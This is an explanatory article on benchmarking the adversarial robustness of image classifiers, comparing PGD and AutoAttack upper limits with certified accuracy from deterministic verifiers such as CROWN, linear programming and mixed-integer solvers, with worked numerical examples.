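# Benchmarking deterministic neural network verifiers under fixed time limits, with PGD attacks as the upper limit

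## What a robustness benchmark measures

An image classifier gives an image a score for each class it has learned and predicts the class with the highest score. When the classifier is a neural network, a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can give a wrong class the highest score. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example, and they use two kinds of program to measure how vulnerable a network is to such images. An attack searches the neighbourhood of a given image for an adversarial example, while a verifier tries to prove that the neighbourhood contains none. A robustness benchmark runs both on the same networks and test images, then counts the images for which the attack finds an adversarial example and those for which the verifier proves that none exists.

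A robustness benchmark is meant to measure the share of images that a network classifies correctly whatever small change an adversary makes. For most networks, nobody can compute this share exactly. Attacks overestimate it because they may miss adversarial examples, and verifiers underestimate it because they may fail to find a proof that exists. Li, Xie and Li (2020) therefore treat attack results as an upper bound on the share and verification results as a lower bound in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of more than twenty certification methods.

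### The region and the margin

"Small" needs a definition before anyone can prove anything about it. Benchmarks usually scale each pixel value to lie between 0 and 1 and fix a perturbation radius ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry, the allowed inputs around an image x₀ are all images x with

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

This region is a box centred on x₀. A common radius for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. Each of the 3,072 values in an image can then move up or down by as much as eight steps on the usual 0–255 colour scale, and all of them can change at once. Even an adversary restricted to whole steps can choose among up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with about 3,780 digits, which is too many to test one by one. The test also becomes meaningless if the radius is too large. Li and colleagues point out that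 at ε = 0.5 an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Within the box, everything depends on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If a network gives a photograph of a cat 4.1 for "cat" and 2.6 for "dog", the margin against "dog" is 1.5. Ten classes make nine margins, and the prediction is right as long as all nine stay above zero. Li and colleagues therefore state verification as a minimisation. For the correct class y and a rival j, find

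M(y, j) = the minimum of f_y(x) − f_j(x) over all x in the box,

where f_y(x) is the network's score for class y. The network is robust at x₀ if M(y, j) is positive for every rival j. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, write the same problem with the signs reversed: they maximise the rival's lead, and robustness means that the maximum is negative.

Finding the minimum exactly is hard. A typical network applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between its layers, and the resulting kinks give the margin many local minima. The exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Programs compute limits on M instead. The margin at any image in the box is at least M, so an attack, which searches for low margins, gives an upper limit. A verifier computes a lower limit, a number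 guaranteed not to exceed M. Suppose that M is 0.3, the lowest margin the attack found is 0.9 and the verifier's lower limit is −0.2. The image stays undecided even though the network is robust there, because the attack found no adversarial example and the verifier didn't prove that none exists.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) plots upper and lower limits, averaged over images, for three networks as the allowed changes to the images grow. The upper curve comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that shifts the image step by step towards a wrong answer while keeping it inside the allowed region. The lower curves come from several verifiers. On the largest network, the curve for one verifier, α-CROWN, falls rapidly as the changes grow, leaving a wide gap in which neither PGD nor α-CROWN can determine whether the network is robust.

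### Three accuracies and their order

A benchmark combines its results for individual images into percentages of one test set. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Certified accuracy is the share that a verifier proves robust within its time limit. PGD accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a PGD attack. The names vary between papers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses "adversarial accuracy" for robust accuracy, and Maleki and Adibi call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", which a reader could easily mistake for the result of an attack.

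The order of the three follows from what each program can establish. A proof covers every image in the box, so every image with a proof is robust, and certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. If an image is robust, its box contains no adversarial example, and PGD cannot find one however long it runs. Every robust image therefore survives PGD, and robust accuracy cannot exceed PGD accuracy. Since all three shares have the same denominator,

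certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ PGD accuracy.

Neither step requires the programs to perform well. A verifier that never proves anything gives a certified accuracy of zero, which is a correct but useless lower limit.

When robustness is defined by the true label, a misclassified image cannot count as robust, because the original image lies in its own box. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) instead defines the property to prove by the network's own prediction on the original image. Under that definition, a verifier can prove that the network gives the same wrong label throughout the box, so a benchmark has to remove misclassified images before counting the robust ones.

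Tjeng and colleagues observed this order directly on networks small enough to verify completely. For a classifier of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their verifier found either a proof or an adversarial example for every test image at ε = 0.1. The network classified 98.11% of the unaltered images correctly. PGD accuracy was 95.89%, robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%, and the best certified accuracy from earlier work was 94.18%. Of the 10,000 test images, PGD had missed 27 vulnerable ones, and the earlier verifier had failed to certify 144 robust ones. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, PGD accuracy was 60.78%, robust accuracy was 51.02%, and the earlier certified accuracy was 37.51%. Without the exact result, robust accuracy could have been anywhere in a range of about 23 percentage points.

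Proofs from different verifiers can be combined because each one is valid by itself. Maleki and Adibi ran a fast verifier on an MNIST network first, then a slower one only on the images the first had not verified. Certified accuracy for the same network rose from 22% with the slower verifier alone to 36%, against an upper limit of 48%, and the running time fell from 156 minutes to 72. Low certified accuracy can thus come from a fragile network or a weak verifier, and only a comparison on a fixed network can show that a difference comes from the verifiers.

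### Sound, complete and incomplete

The lower limit holds only if the verifier is sound, meaning it never returns "proved" for a false property. Szász and colleagues define completeness as the converse: the verifier returns "true" whenever the property is true. Taken literally, this definition counts any attack as a complete verifier if it answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample, an allowed input on which the property fails. Such an attack would answer "true" for every robust image, but also for many that are not robust. In benchmarking, a complete verifier normally means a sound one that, given enough time, ends with either a proof or a counterexample.

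Tjeng and colleagues distinguish complete from incomplete verifiers by how they treat the set of outputs that the box can produce. A complete verifier reasons about that set exactly, while an incomplete verifier replaces it with a larger, simpler set that encloses it. If the larger set contains no wrong prediction, neither does the exact set, so the proof is valid. If the larger set does contain one, it may lie in the part that the simplification added, so the verifier cannot reach a conclusion. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, labels this outcome "don't know". A sound but incomplete verifier therefore produces false negatives but no false positives.

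Tjeng and colleagues note that complete verifiers behave like incomplete ones under a time limit. They settle only some of the images, though a longer limit lets them settle more.

### When the order fails

A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong results if its code has errors. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained 26 small networks and planted 206 counterexamples in them at known places. Neither PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps nor AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, could find them. Three established verifiers nevertheless returned "proved" for some of the images with planted counterexamples. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, the verifier α,β-CROWN, in one of its two modes, "proved" all nine images. On those nine, certified accuracy and PGD accuracy were both 100%, while robust accuracy was 0%. Because the certified figure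 did not exceed the PGD figure, comparing the two would not have revealed the error. The cause was a wrong assumption in a software library about one type of layer, which the library's developers have since corrected.

Certified accuracy can also exceed PGD accuracy when the verifier and the attack are run on different regions. For example, certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 may well be higher than PGD accuracy at 8/255. If the verifier has the larger region instead, certified accuracy stays below PGD accuracy and the gap only widens, since a network that is robust in the larger box is also robust in the smaller one. A numerical tolerance can create a small mismatch of the same kind. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions of this annual contest accepted counterexamples that slightly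 violated the constraints. One tool could then prove the original property while another returned a counterexample from just outside the box, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked inputs against the exact region.

Using different test images also makes results hard to compare. Verification is slow, so benchmarks often test only a sample of images. With 100 images, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of between four and five percentage points, so certified accuracy on one sample can exceed PGD accuracy on another by chance.

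Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers, while a deployed network rounds after each operation, so its result depends on the order of the operations. For example, in double precision 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. They built networks that detect such details of the environment they run in and then misbehave, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Those networks were designed to exploit rounding, however. In an ordinary benchmark, rounding probably matters mostly for images whose smallest margin is very close to zero.

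### Deterministic and probabilistic proofs

All of this concerns deterministic verifiers, whose proofs hold with certainty. Randomized smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to it and returns the class that f is most likely to give to the noisy copies. Suppose that f gives the leading class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then the prediction of g cannot change within the radius

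R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The radius here is a Euclidean (ℓ2) distance.

The theorem is certain, but nobody can calculate its two probabilities exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and the procedure abstains if the leading class does not stand out clearly. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. That allows up to ten false certificates on average over 10,000 images, so Cohen and colleagues call their result "approximate" certified accuracy.

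Li and colleagues score the two groups separately because the certificates differ in meaning and apply to different systems. The difference in systems matters more, since a failure rate of 0.1% barely changes a percentage. A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so the PGD accuracy of the base network f is not an upper limit on the certified accuracy of g. Cohen and colleagues found certified accuracies for smoothed classifiers well above the accuracy under attack of an undefended network with the same architecture. Different norms also complicate the comparison, because converting an ℓ2 radius into a guaranteed ℓ∞ radius means dividing by the square root of the number of pixel values (about 55 for CIFAR-10).

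### From single images to percentages

Ladner and colleagues define an instance as a property, a network and a time limit. In a robustness benchmark, each test image yields one instance, which has five possible outcomes: the network misclassifies the image before any attack, an attack or a verifier finds a counterexample, the verifier proves the image robust, the verifier stops without an answer because its bounds are too loose, or the verifier runs out of time. When incomplete verifiers leave an image undecided, it is mostly because their bounds are too loose, while complete verifiers mostly run out of time.

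The table shows these outcomes for 100 hypothetical images. PGD found all the counterexamples counted in it. The robust accuracy column includes 13 of the 18 undecided images as robust, but in a real benchmark this number would be unknown.

| Outcome | Images | Count towards certified accuracy | Count towards robust accuracy | Count towards PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified before any attack | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
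| Counterexample found | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proved robust | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Undecided, bounds too loose | 11 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Undecided, time ran out | 7 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 53 | 58 |

The network classifies 88% of the unaltered images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 40% and its PGD accuracy is 58%. The 18 undecided images account for the difference. Published scores rarely separate the two kinds of undecided image. Li and colleagues count both as not robust, and the competition gives zero points for a timeout, a runtime error or an "unknown".

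The two kinds of unresolved image need different remedies. A longer time limit may settle some of the seven images on which the verifier ran out of time, but the other eleven need a verifier with tighter bounds. More time can also lower the upper limit on robust accuracy. If a complete verifier found counterexamples for two of the five vulnerable images that PGD had missed, PGD accuracy would stay at 58%, but robust accuracy could be at most 56%.

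## How a PGD attack gives the upper limit

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for an adversarial example by changing an image in many small steps, each meant to make the network's answer worse. PGD accuracy lies above robust accuracy by an amount that depends on how thorough the search is, which varies with the settings and the network under attack.

### The steps of the attack

PGD needs a single number, the loss, that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, it equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, so a higher loss always means a lower margin. With ten classes, a higher loss usually means a lower margin, but not always.

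The attack also needs the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. One backward pass through the network yields the rates for all pixel values at once. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ),

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, y is the correct class, L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. A complete attack runs as follows.

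1. Pick a random point in the box around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and keep only its signs: +1, −1 or 0 for each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Set any value that has left the box to the nearest allowed value, and keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Run the network on the result. If a rival class now has the highest score, stop, because this image is a counterexample. Otherwise return to step 2 until the steps run out.
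6. Restart from a new random point, up to a fixed number of times. One successful run is enough.

With a radius of 8, a pixel whose original value is 100 on the 0–255 scale may range from 92 to 108. If the attack starts at 105 with a step of 2, and the loss rises with the pixel's value, the first step moves the value to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection sets back to 108. It stays there unless the sign of its gradient changes.

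Taking the sign of the gradient suits the ℓ∞ norm because the loss is almost linear over a short distance, and a linear function on a box increases most when every coordinate moves by the full amount allowed. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single such step of length ε. PGD recomputes the gradient after each short step, so it can follow a curved path.

Each step changes a pixel value by at most α, so a run can change it by at most α times the number of steps. A hundred steps of ε/50 add up to 2ε, the full width of the box, so a run can start at one face and end at the opposite one. Twenty steps of the same size cover at most a fifth of the width, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, which can cover two thirds of the width.

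### A counterexample that PGD misses

An example with a single input value shows how the search can fail. Let x range over [−1, 1], so that ε = 1, and let the smallest margin at x be

m(x) = min( 0.3 + |x + 0.5|, −0.1 + 4·|x − 0.9| ).

The graph of the margin m has two valleys. The wide one reaches its lowest point, 0.3, at x = −0.5. The narrow one goes down to −0.1 at x = 0.9, and m is negative only between 0.875 and 0.925, which is a fortieth of the region. The valleys meet at x = 0.54, where m is 1.34.

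Suppose that PGD lowers m directly, with 100 steps of 0.02. A run that starts to the right of 0.54 moves into the narrow valley and finds a counterexample, while one that starts to the left settles around −0.5 with a margin near 0.3 and finds none. The left part makes up 1.54 of the total length of 2, so a single random start fails 77% of the time. The probability that ten independent starts all fail is 0.77¹⁰, about 7%, and it takes 18 starts to bring this below 1%.

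The number and size of the steps also matter. With five steps of 0.02, a run succeeds only if it starts above 0.775, so the failure rate rises from 77% to 89%. Steps of 0.1 are too coarse. A run from 0.65 goes to 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, then alternates between the last two points, where the margin is 0.1. About half of the starts in the narrow valley fail this way.

An image has hundreds or thousands of input values, and the share of the box from which PGD reaches a counterexample can be far smaller than 23%. Tjeng and colleagues point out that this share equals the chance that one random start succeeds. If it is 0.1%, a thousand random starts all fail 37% of the time.

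Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that such cases are rare. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate maxima of the loss, nearly all with similar values. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does. They also said their experiments could not rule out isolated maxima with much higher values, such as the narrow valley.

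Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested how close a gradient attack comes to finding the nearest adversarial example on an MNIST network with 72 hidden neurons. For ten images and nine wrong classes each, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is iterative like PGD, and then used the complete verifier Reluplex to find the nearest adversarial example. Under the ℓ∞ norm, in the cases that Reluplex finished, the nearest example was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack had found, and in many cases it was 30% or 40% closer. Gradient descent had stopped in a local minimum, and starting it after random steps did not help much. Starting it after a small step towards the nearest example did help, but an attacker would not know which direction that was.

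### What loosens the limit

The most obvious cause of a loose limit is a small budget. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with increasing effort:

| Attack | Gradient computations per image, at most | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
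| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

All of these figures are valid upper limits for the same network, so a "PGD accuracy" means little without the attack's settings. The number of steps alone is a poor guide to the attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that, with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few steps.

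The loss can also lead the search away from a misclassified point. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and all nine rivals score 3. The prediction is right, and the cross-entropy is 0.80. At another point in the box, one rival scores 5.1 and the other eight score 0. The prediction is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.77, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy ranks the first point higher. Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids this problem because it is the smallest margin with its sign reversed. When Croce and Hein ran the same version of PGD on 43 networks, average accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss.

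Masked gradients cause the largest errors. A network has masked gradients when its gradients give an attack no useful direction, although counterexamples exist. The scale of the scores alone can cause this. If the correct class's score is at least 120 above every other score, each other class has a probability of at most e⁻¹²⁰, which rounds to zero in single precision. The cross-entropy gradient and its signs are then also zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point. Dividing all scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged and restores a usable gradient.

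Croce and Hein observed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Even an improved version of PGD using cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, while other attacks reduced it to about 40%.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that attack results would no longer depend on how carefully someone tunes the attack to each network. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

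Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the box in one step, and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-step run, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that check and the step size did not change then. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

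One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, the maximum runs over its rivals, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the smallest margin, and the division removes the effect of scale. Scores of 40, 10 and 0 give −0.75, as do scores of 4, 1 and 0. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.

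The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defences from recent papers. It found lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one defence, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. For one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave an upper limit of 89.48% on robust accuracy, while Auto-PGD with the new loss gave 0%.

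On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks for every network. One network had a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3. The paper that introduced it had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack lowered this upper limit to 93.96%. This narrowed the range in which the network's robust accuracy could lie from about three percentage points to 0.64, with no change in certified accuracy.

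AutoAttack became the usual standard for comparing defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended networks. The leaderboard lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and, separately, its best known accuracy, because a stronger or better adapted attack may lower the AutoAttack figure. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so no fast attack can be expected to find one whenever it exists.

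### Attacks compared with exact answers

Only a complete verifier can show how many counterexamples an attack has missed. Tjeng and colleagues made the first such comparison on whole test sets. They wrote each network as a mixed-integer program, a system of linear constraints in which an on/off variable represents each ReLU whose state is uncertain. A solver then had up to 1,200 seconds per image to find a counterexample or prove that none existed. It found counterexamples for every image on which PGD had succeeded and for some on which PGD had failed. The table gives their error rates as accuracies.

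| Network | ε | PGD accuracy | Upper limit from the solver's counterexamples | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 89.32% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 74.21% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.88% | 75.81% |
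| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 90.26% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 88.49% | 85.64% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% |

Where the last two columns agree, the solver settled every image, so the figure is the exact robust accuracy. The four small convolutional MNIST networks share a design and a training method, but each was trained separately for its own radius. Of the images these networks classified correctly but that had a counterexample, PGD missed 11% at ε = 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4.

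PGD was more likely to miss an image when its nearest counterexample was almost ε away. Tjeng and colleagues grouped vulnerable images by this distance and measured how often PGD succeeded from one random start. It nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. A counterexample near the edge of the box probably belongs to a small region of wrong answers that PGD reaches from few starting points. Tjeng and colleagues noted that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many counterexamples just inside the radius, which would make it look robust when tested with PGD even though it isn't.

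Later researchers used these results to judge other attacks. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared modified gradient attacks with the solver's results on several of the same networks. It gave ordinary PGD five random starts so that it evaluated the network as many times as the modified attacks did.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, measured the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example instead of counting successful attacks. They trained small networks, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, in nine configurations each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On about 2,250 images per dataset, they ran seven simple attacks, including PGD, and kept the nearest adversarial example found. They then computed the true nearest one with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. The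 attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.09% for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. A group of settings that needed less computation did about as well (4.65% and 2.04%) and took about eight hours on one desktop computer. Running the stronger settings and the exact solver took about 45,000 core-hours in total.

A 4% overestimate matters only for images near the threshold. At ε = 0.1, an image whose nearest counterexample lies at 0.097 wrongly survives the attack because it appears safe up to 0.101, whereas one whose nearest counterexample lies at 0.05 is still caught. The error in the upper limit therefore depends on how many images are that close to the threshold, and training for a particular radius may well bring more images that close. This may explain why PGD missed 43% of vulnerable images at ε = 0.4 even though the average errors here are small. Marro and Lombardi also combined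 several attacks and excluded the 12% of MNIST and 16% of CIFAR-10 adversarial examples for which the solver did not reach an exact optimum. Those examples may also have been harder for the attacks.

### Binarized networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, found much larger errors in networks whose weights and intermediate values can take only a few discrete values. These networks are well suited to exact verification because a logic solver can reason about them without rounding errors. PGD works poorly on them because their neurons output only the sign of their input, which makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere. Both training and attack therefore have to use the gradient of a smoother function.

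Jia and Rinard tried several replacements on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. The first two used fixed functions. The third, which they call adaptive, adjusted the function during training to make PGD as successful as possible. The fourth also trained on counterexamples that the solver found after PGD had failed.

| Replacement gradient | PGD accuracy | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tanh | 22.79% | 11.13% |
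| Tanh | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Adaptive | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Adaptive, with the solver's counterexamples | 26.41% | 22.55% |

Between the second row and the third, PGD accuracy fell by 0.29 percentage points while robust accuracy rose by 5.38. Anyone who chose between these two networks by PGD accuracy would have picked the less robust one. A second experiment, which varied a penalty meant to make verification faster, gave a similar result. As the penalty grew from its lowest nonzero setting to its highest, PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 27.06% to 24.69%, and exact robust accuracy rose from 19.28% to 20.08%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, two networks both had a PGD accuracy of 87.82%, but their robust accuracies were 69.04% and 72.48%.

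The solver settled every image in these comparisons, so the whole difference between the two accuracies comes from counterexamples that PGD missed. PGD can also miss many counterexamples in ordinary ReLU networks. Jia and Rinard list earlier results for a small MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 80.68% and a PGD accuracy of 92.05% at ε = 0.3. The verifier ran out of time on 1.02% of the images, so robust accuracy can be at most 81.70%. PGD therefore missed counterexamples for at least 10.35% of the images, while a longer time limit could have raised certified accuracy by at most 1.02 percentage points.

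## How verifiers give the lower limit, and why they run out of time

A verifier proves an image robust when its lower limit on the margin is positive for every rival class. It can compute this limit by replacing each ReLU with a simpler shape that encloses it, which is fast but makes the limit too low. It can also split the problem into cases where each ReLU is linear, which makes the limit exact but may take exponentially long. Most current tools use both methods.

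Two small margins are enough to compare the methods. The first contains one neuron:

m₁(x) = 0.5 − x + 2·ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

It equals 0.5 + |x|, so its true minimum is 0.5, at x = 0. The second contains two neurons that compute the same thing, one added and one subtracted:

m₂(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

It equals 0.25 everywhere, but most methods handle each neuron separately, so they cannot use the fact that the two cancel. The table lists the methods roughly from least to most computation. Branch and bound comes last because it runs another method many times, though on current hardware it often finishes before the three above it.

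| Method | Lower limit on m₁ (true minimum 0.5) | Lower limit on m₂ (true minimum 0.25) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.5 | −0.75 | Each value has its own range, with no link to the others |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 or 1 (CROWN, DeepPoly) | −0.5 | −0.75 | Slopes fixed in advance |
| Linear bounds, optimised slopes (α-CROWN) | 0.5 | −0.25 | One neuron at a time |
| Linear programming | 0.5 | −0.25 | One neuron at a time, slow solver |
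| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.5 | −0.25 | Very slow solver |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.5 | 0.25 | Exponential worst case |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 | 0.25 | Exponential worst case |

### Interval bounds and unstable neurons

Interval bound propagation takes a range for each pixel value and computes a range for each value inside the network, one layer at a time. For a layer that computes Wx + b from inputs between l and u, the lower limit is W⁺l + W⁻u + b, where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Swapping l and u gives the upper limit. The ReLU then raises any negative limit to zero. This takes four matrix-vector products per layer, about as much computation as running the network a few times.

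For m₁, −x lies between −1 and 1 and 2·ReLU(x) between 0 and 2, so the lower limit is 0.5 − 1 + 0 = −0.5. No input produces this value, because −x is −1 only at x = 1, where 2·ReLU(x) is 2. Intervals lose precision this way at every layer of a deep network, and Li and colleagues report that intervals yield only trivial limits for networks not trained with them in mind.

The ranges also show which ReLUs make verification harder. If a neuron's input can't be negative anywhere in the box, its ReLU passes the input through unchanged, and if the input can't be positive, the ReLU outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and a verifier can treat it exactly because it acts as a linear function. A neuron whose range includes both negative and positive values is unstable. A larger ε widens the ranges and makes more neurons unstable.

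### Linear bounds: CROWN and DeepPoly

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, keep the link to the input that intervals lose. For an unstable neuron whose input x lies between l and u, they enclose the ReLU between two straight lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The calculation runs backwards from the margin to the pixels. At each ReLU layer, the verifier substitutes the lower line for a neuron with a positive coefficient and the upper line for one with a negative coefficient, so that the result can only go down. At the pixels it has a linear function a·x + c that lies below the margin throughout the box. The minimum of this function over an ℓ∞ box of radius ε around x₀ is

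a·x₀ + c − ε·‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

For m₁ the linear function is 0.5 + (2α − 1)x, and its minimum is 0.5 − |2α − 1|. The usual rule sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Here both choices leave the same area and give a minimum of −0.5, which is no better than the interval bound.

The verifier also needs l and u for each hidden neuron, which it finds by treating that neuron as the output and running the same backward calculation. According to Li and colleagues, the amount of computation therefore grows with the cube of the layer width, compared with the square for intervals. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that CROWN still took only 0.1 seconds per image on an adversarially trained MNIST network. It certified 1.0% of the images, while PGD accuracy was 76.5%. A longer time limit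 would not raise the 1.0%, because the calculation has already finished.

Errors accumulate with depth. A loose range in one layer puts the upper line too high in the next, which loosens the ranges after it. Li and colleagues found that linear relaxations certify almost nothing in networks deeper than about ten layers.

### Optimised slopes and linear programming

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower limit, so a verifier is free to search for the best one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, do this by gradient ascent, with a separate α for each unstable neuron. The method, now known as α-CROWN, computes

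max over α of ( min over x in the box of the linear function ).

For m₁ the best slope is 0.5, which makes the lower line x/2. Twice this line cancels the −x, so the limit rises from −0.5 to the exact value of 0.5. The search can stop after any number of steps and the limit is still valid. For m₂ the limit reaches only −0.25. The remaining gap comes from the upper line of the subtracted neuron, which is 0.5 at x = 0, where the ReLU is 0. Changing α does not affect that line.

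Linear programming uses two lower lines at once, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x, where z is the neuron's output. Together with the upper line z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), they form a triangle around the ReLU. The solver takes these constraints for every unstable neuron and returns the lowest margin they allow. For both small margins, this result equals the α-CROWN limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the two limits agree whenever the slopes are optimal and both methods use the same ranges for the hidden neurons.

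These methods differ greatly in speed. According to Li and colleagues, linear programming takes several hours to several days per image on a typical CIFAR-10 network when the ranges are also computed by linear programming. Linear bounds are faster because they need only matrix products, which a graphics processor (GPU) computes in parallel, while linear programming solvers are hard to parallelise.

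α-CROWN can even give the tighter limit of the two. A linear program needs l and u as fixed numbers, because they multiply other variables in the constraints. In α-CROWN, l and u themselves depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so the same gradient ascent can tighten them too. Suppose an earlier calculation had given the neurons in m₂ an upper limit of 3 instead of 1. The upper line at x = 0 would then be 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the limit on m₂ would fall from −0.25 to −0.5.

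With l and u fixed, no method that encloses each ReLU separately can give a tighter relaxation than the triangle. Li and colleagues call this limit the convex barrier. Linear programming usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than a complete verifier does. Multi-neuron relaxations avoid this limit by enclosing a few neurons together, typically up to five. Enclosing both neurons of m₂ together would give 0.25. The number of constraints can grow exponentially with group size, so these methods keep only the most useful ones.

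### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU: z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z² = z·x. The last equation forces z to be either 0 or x, but it is not linear, so the method assigns a variable to every product of two values in the network and arranges them in a matrix. If the matrix had rank one, the products would be consistent with a single input, and the answer would be exact. The solver drops the rank condition and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which makes the problem convex and lowers the limit.

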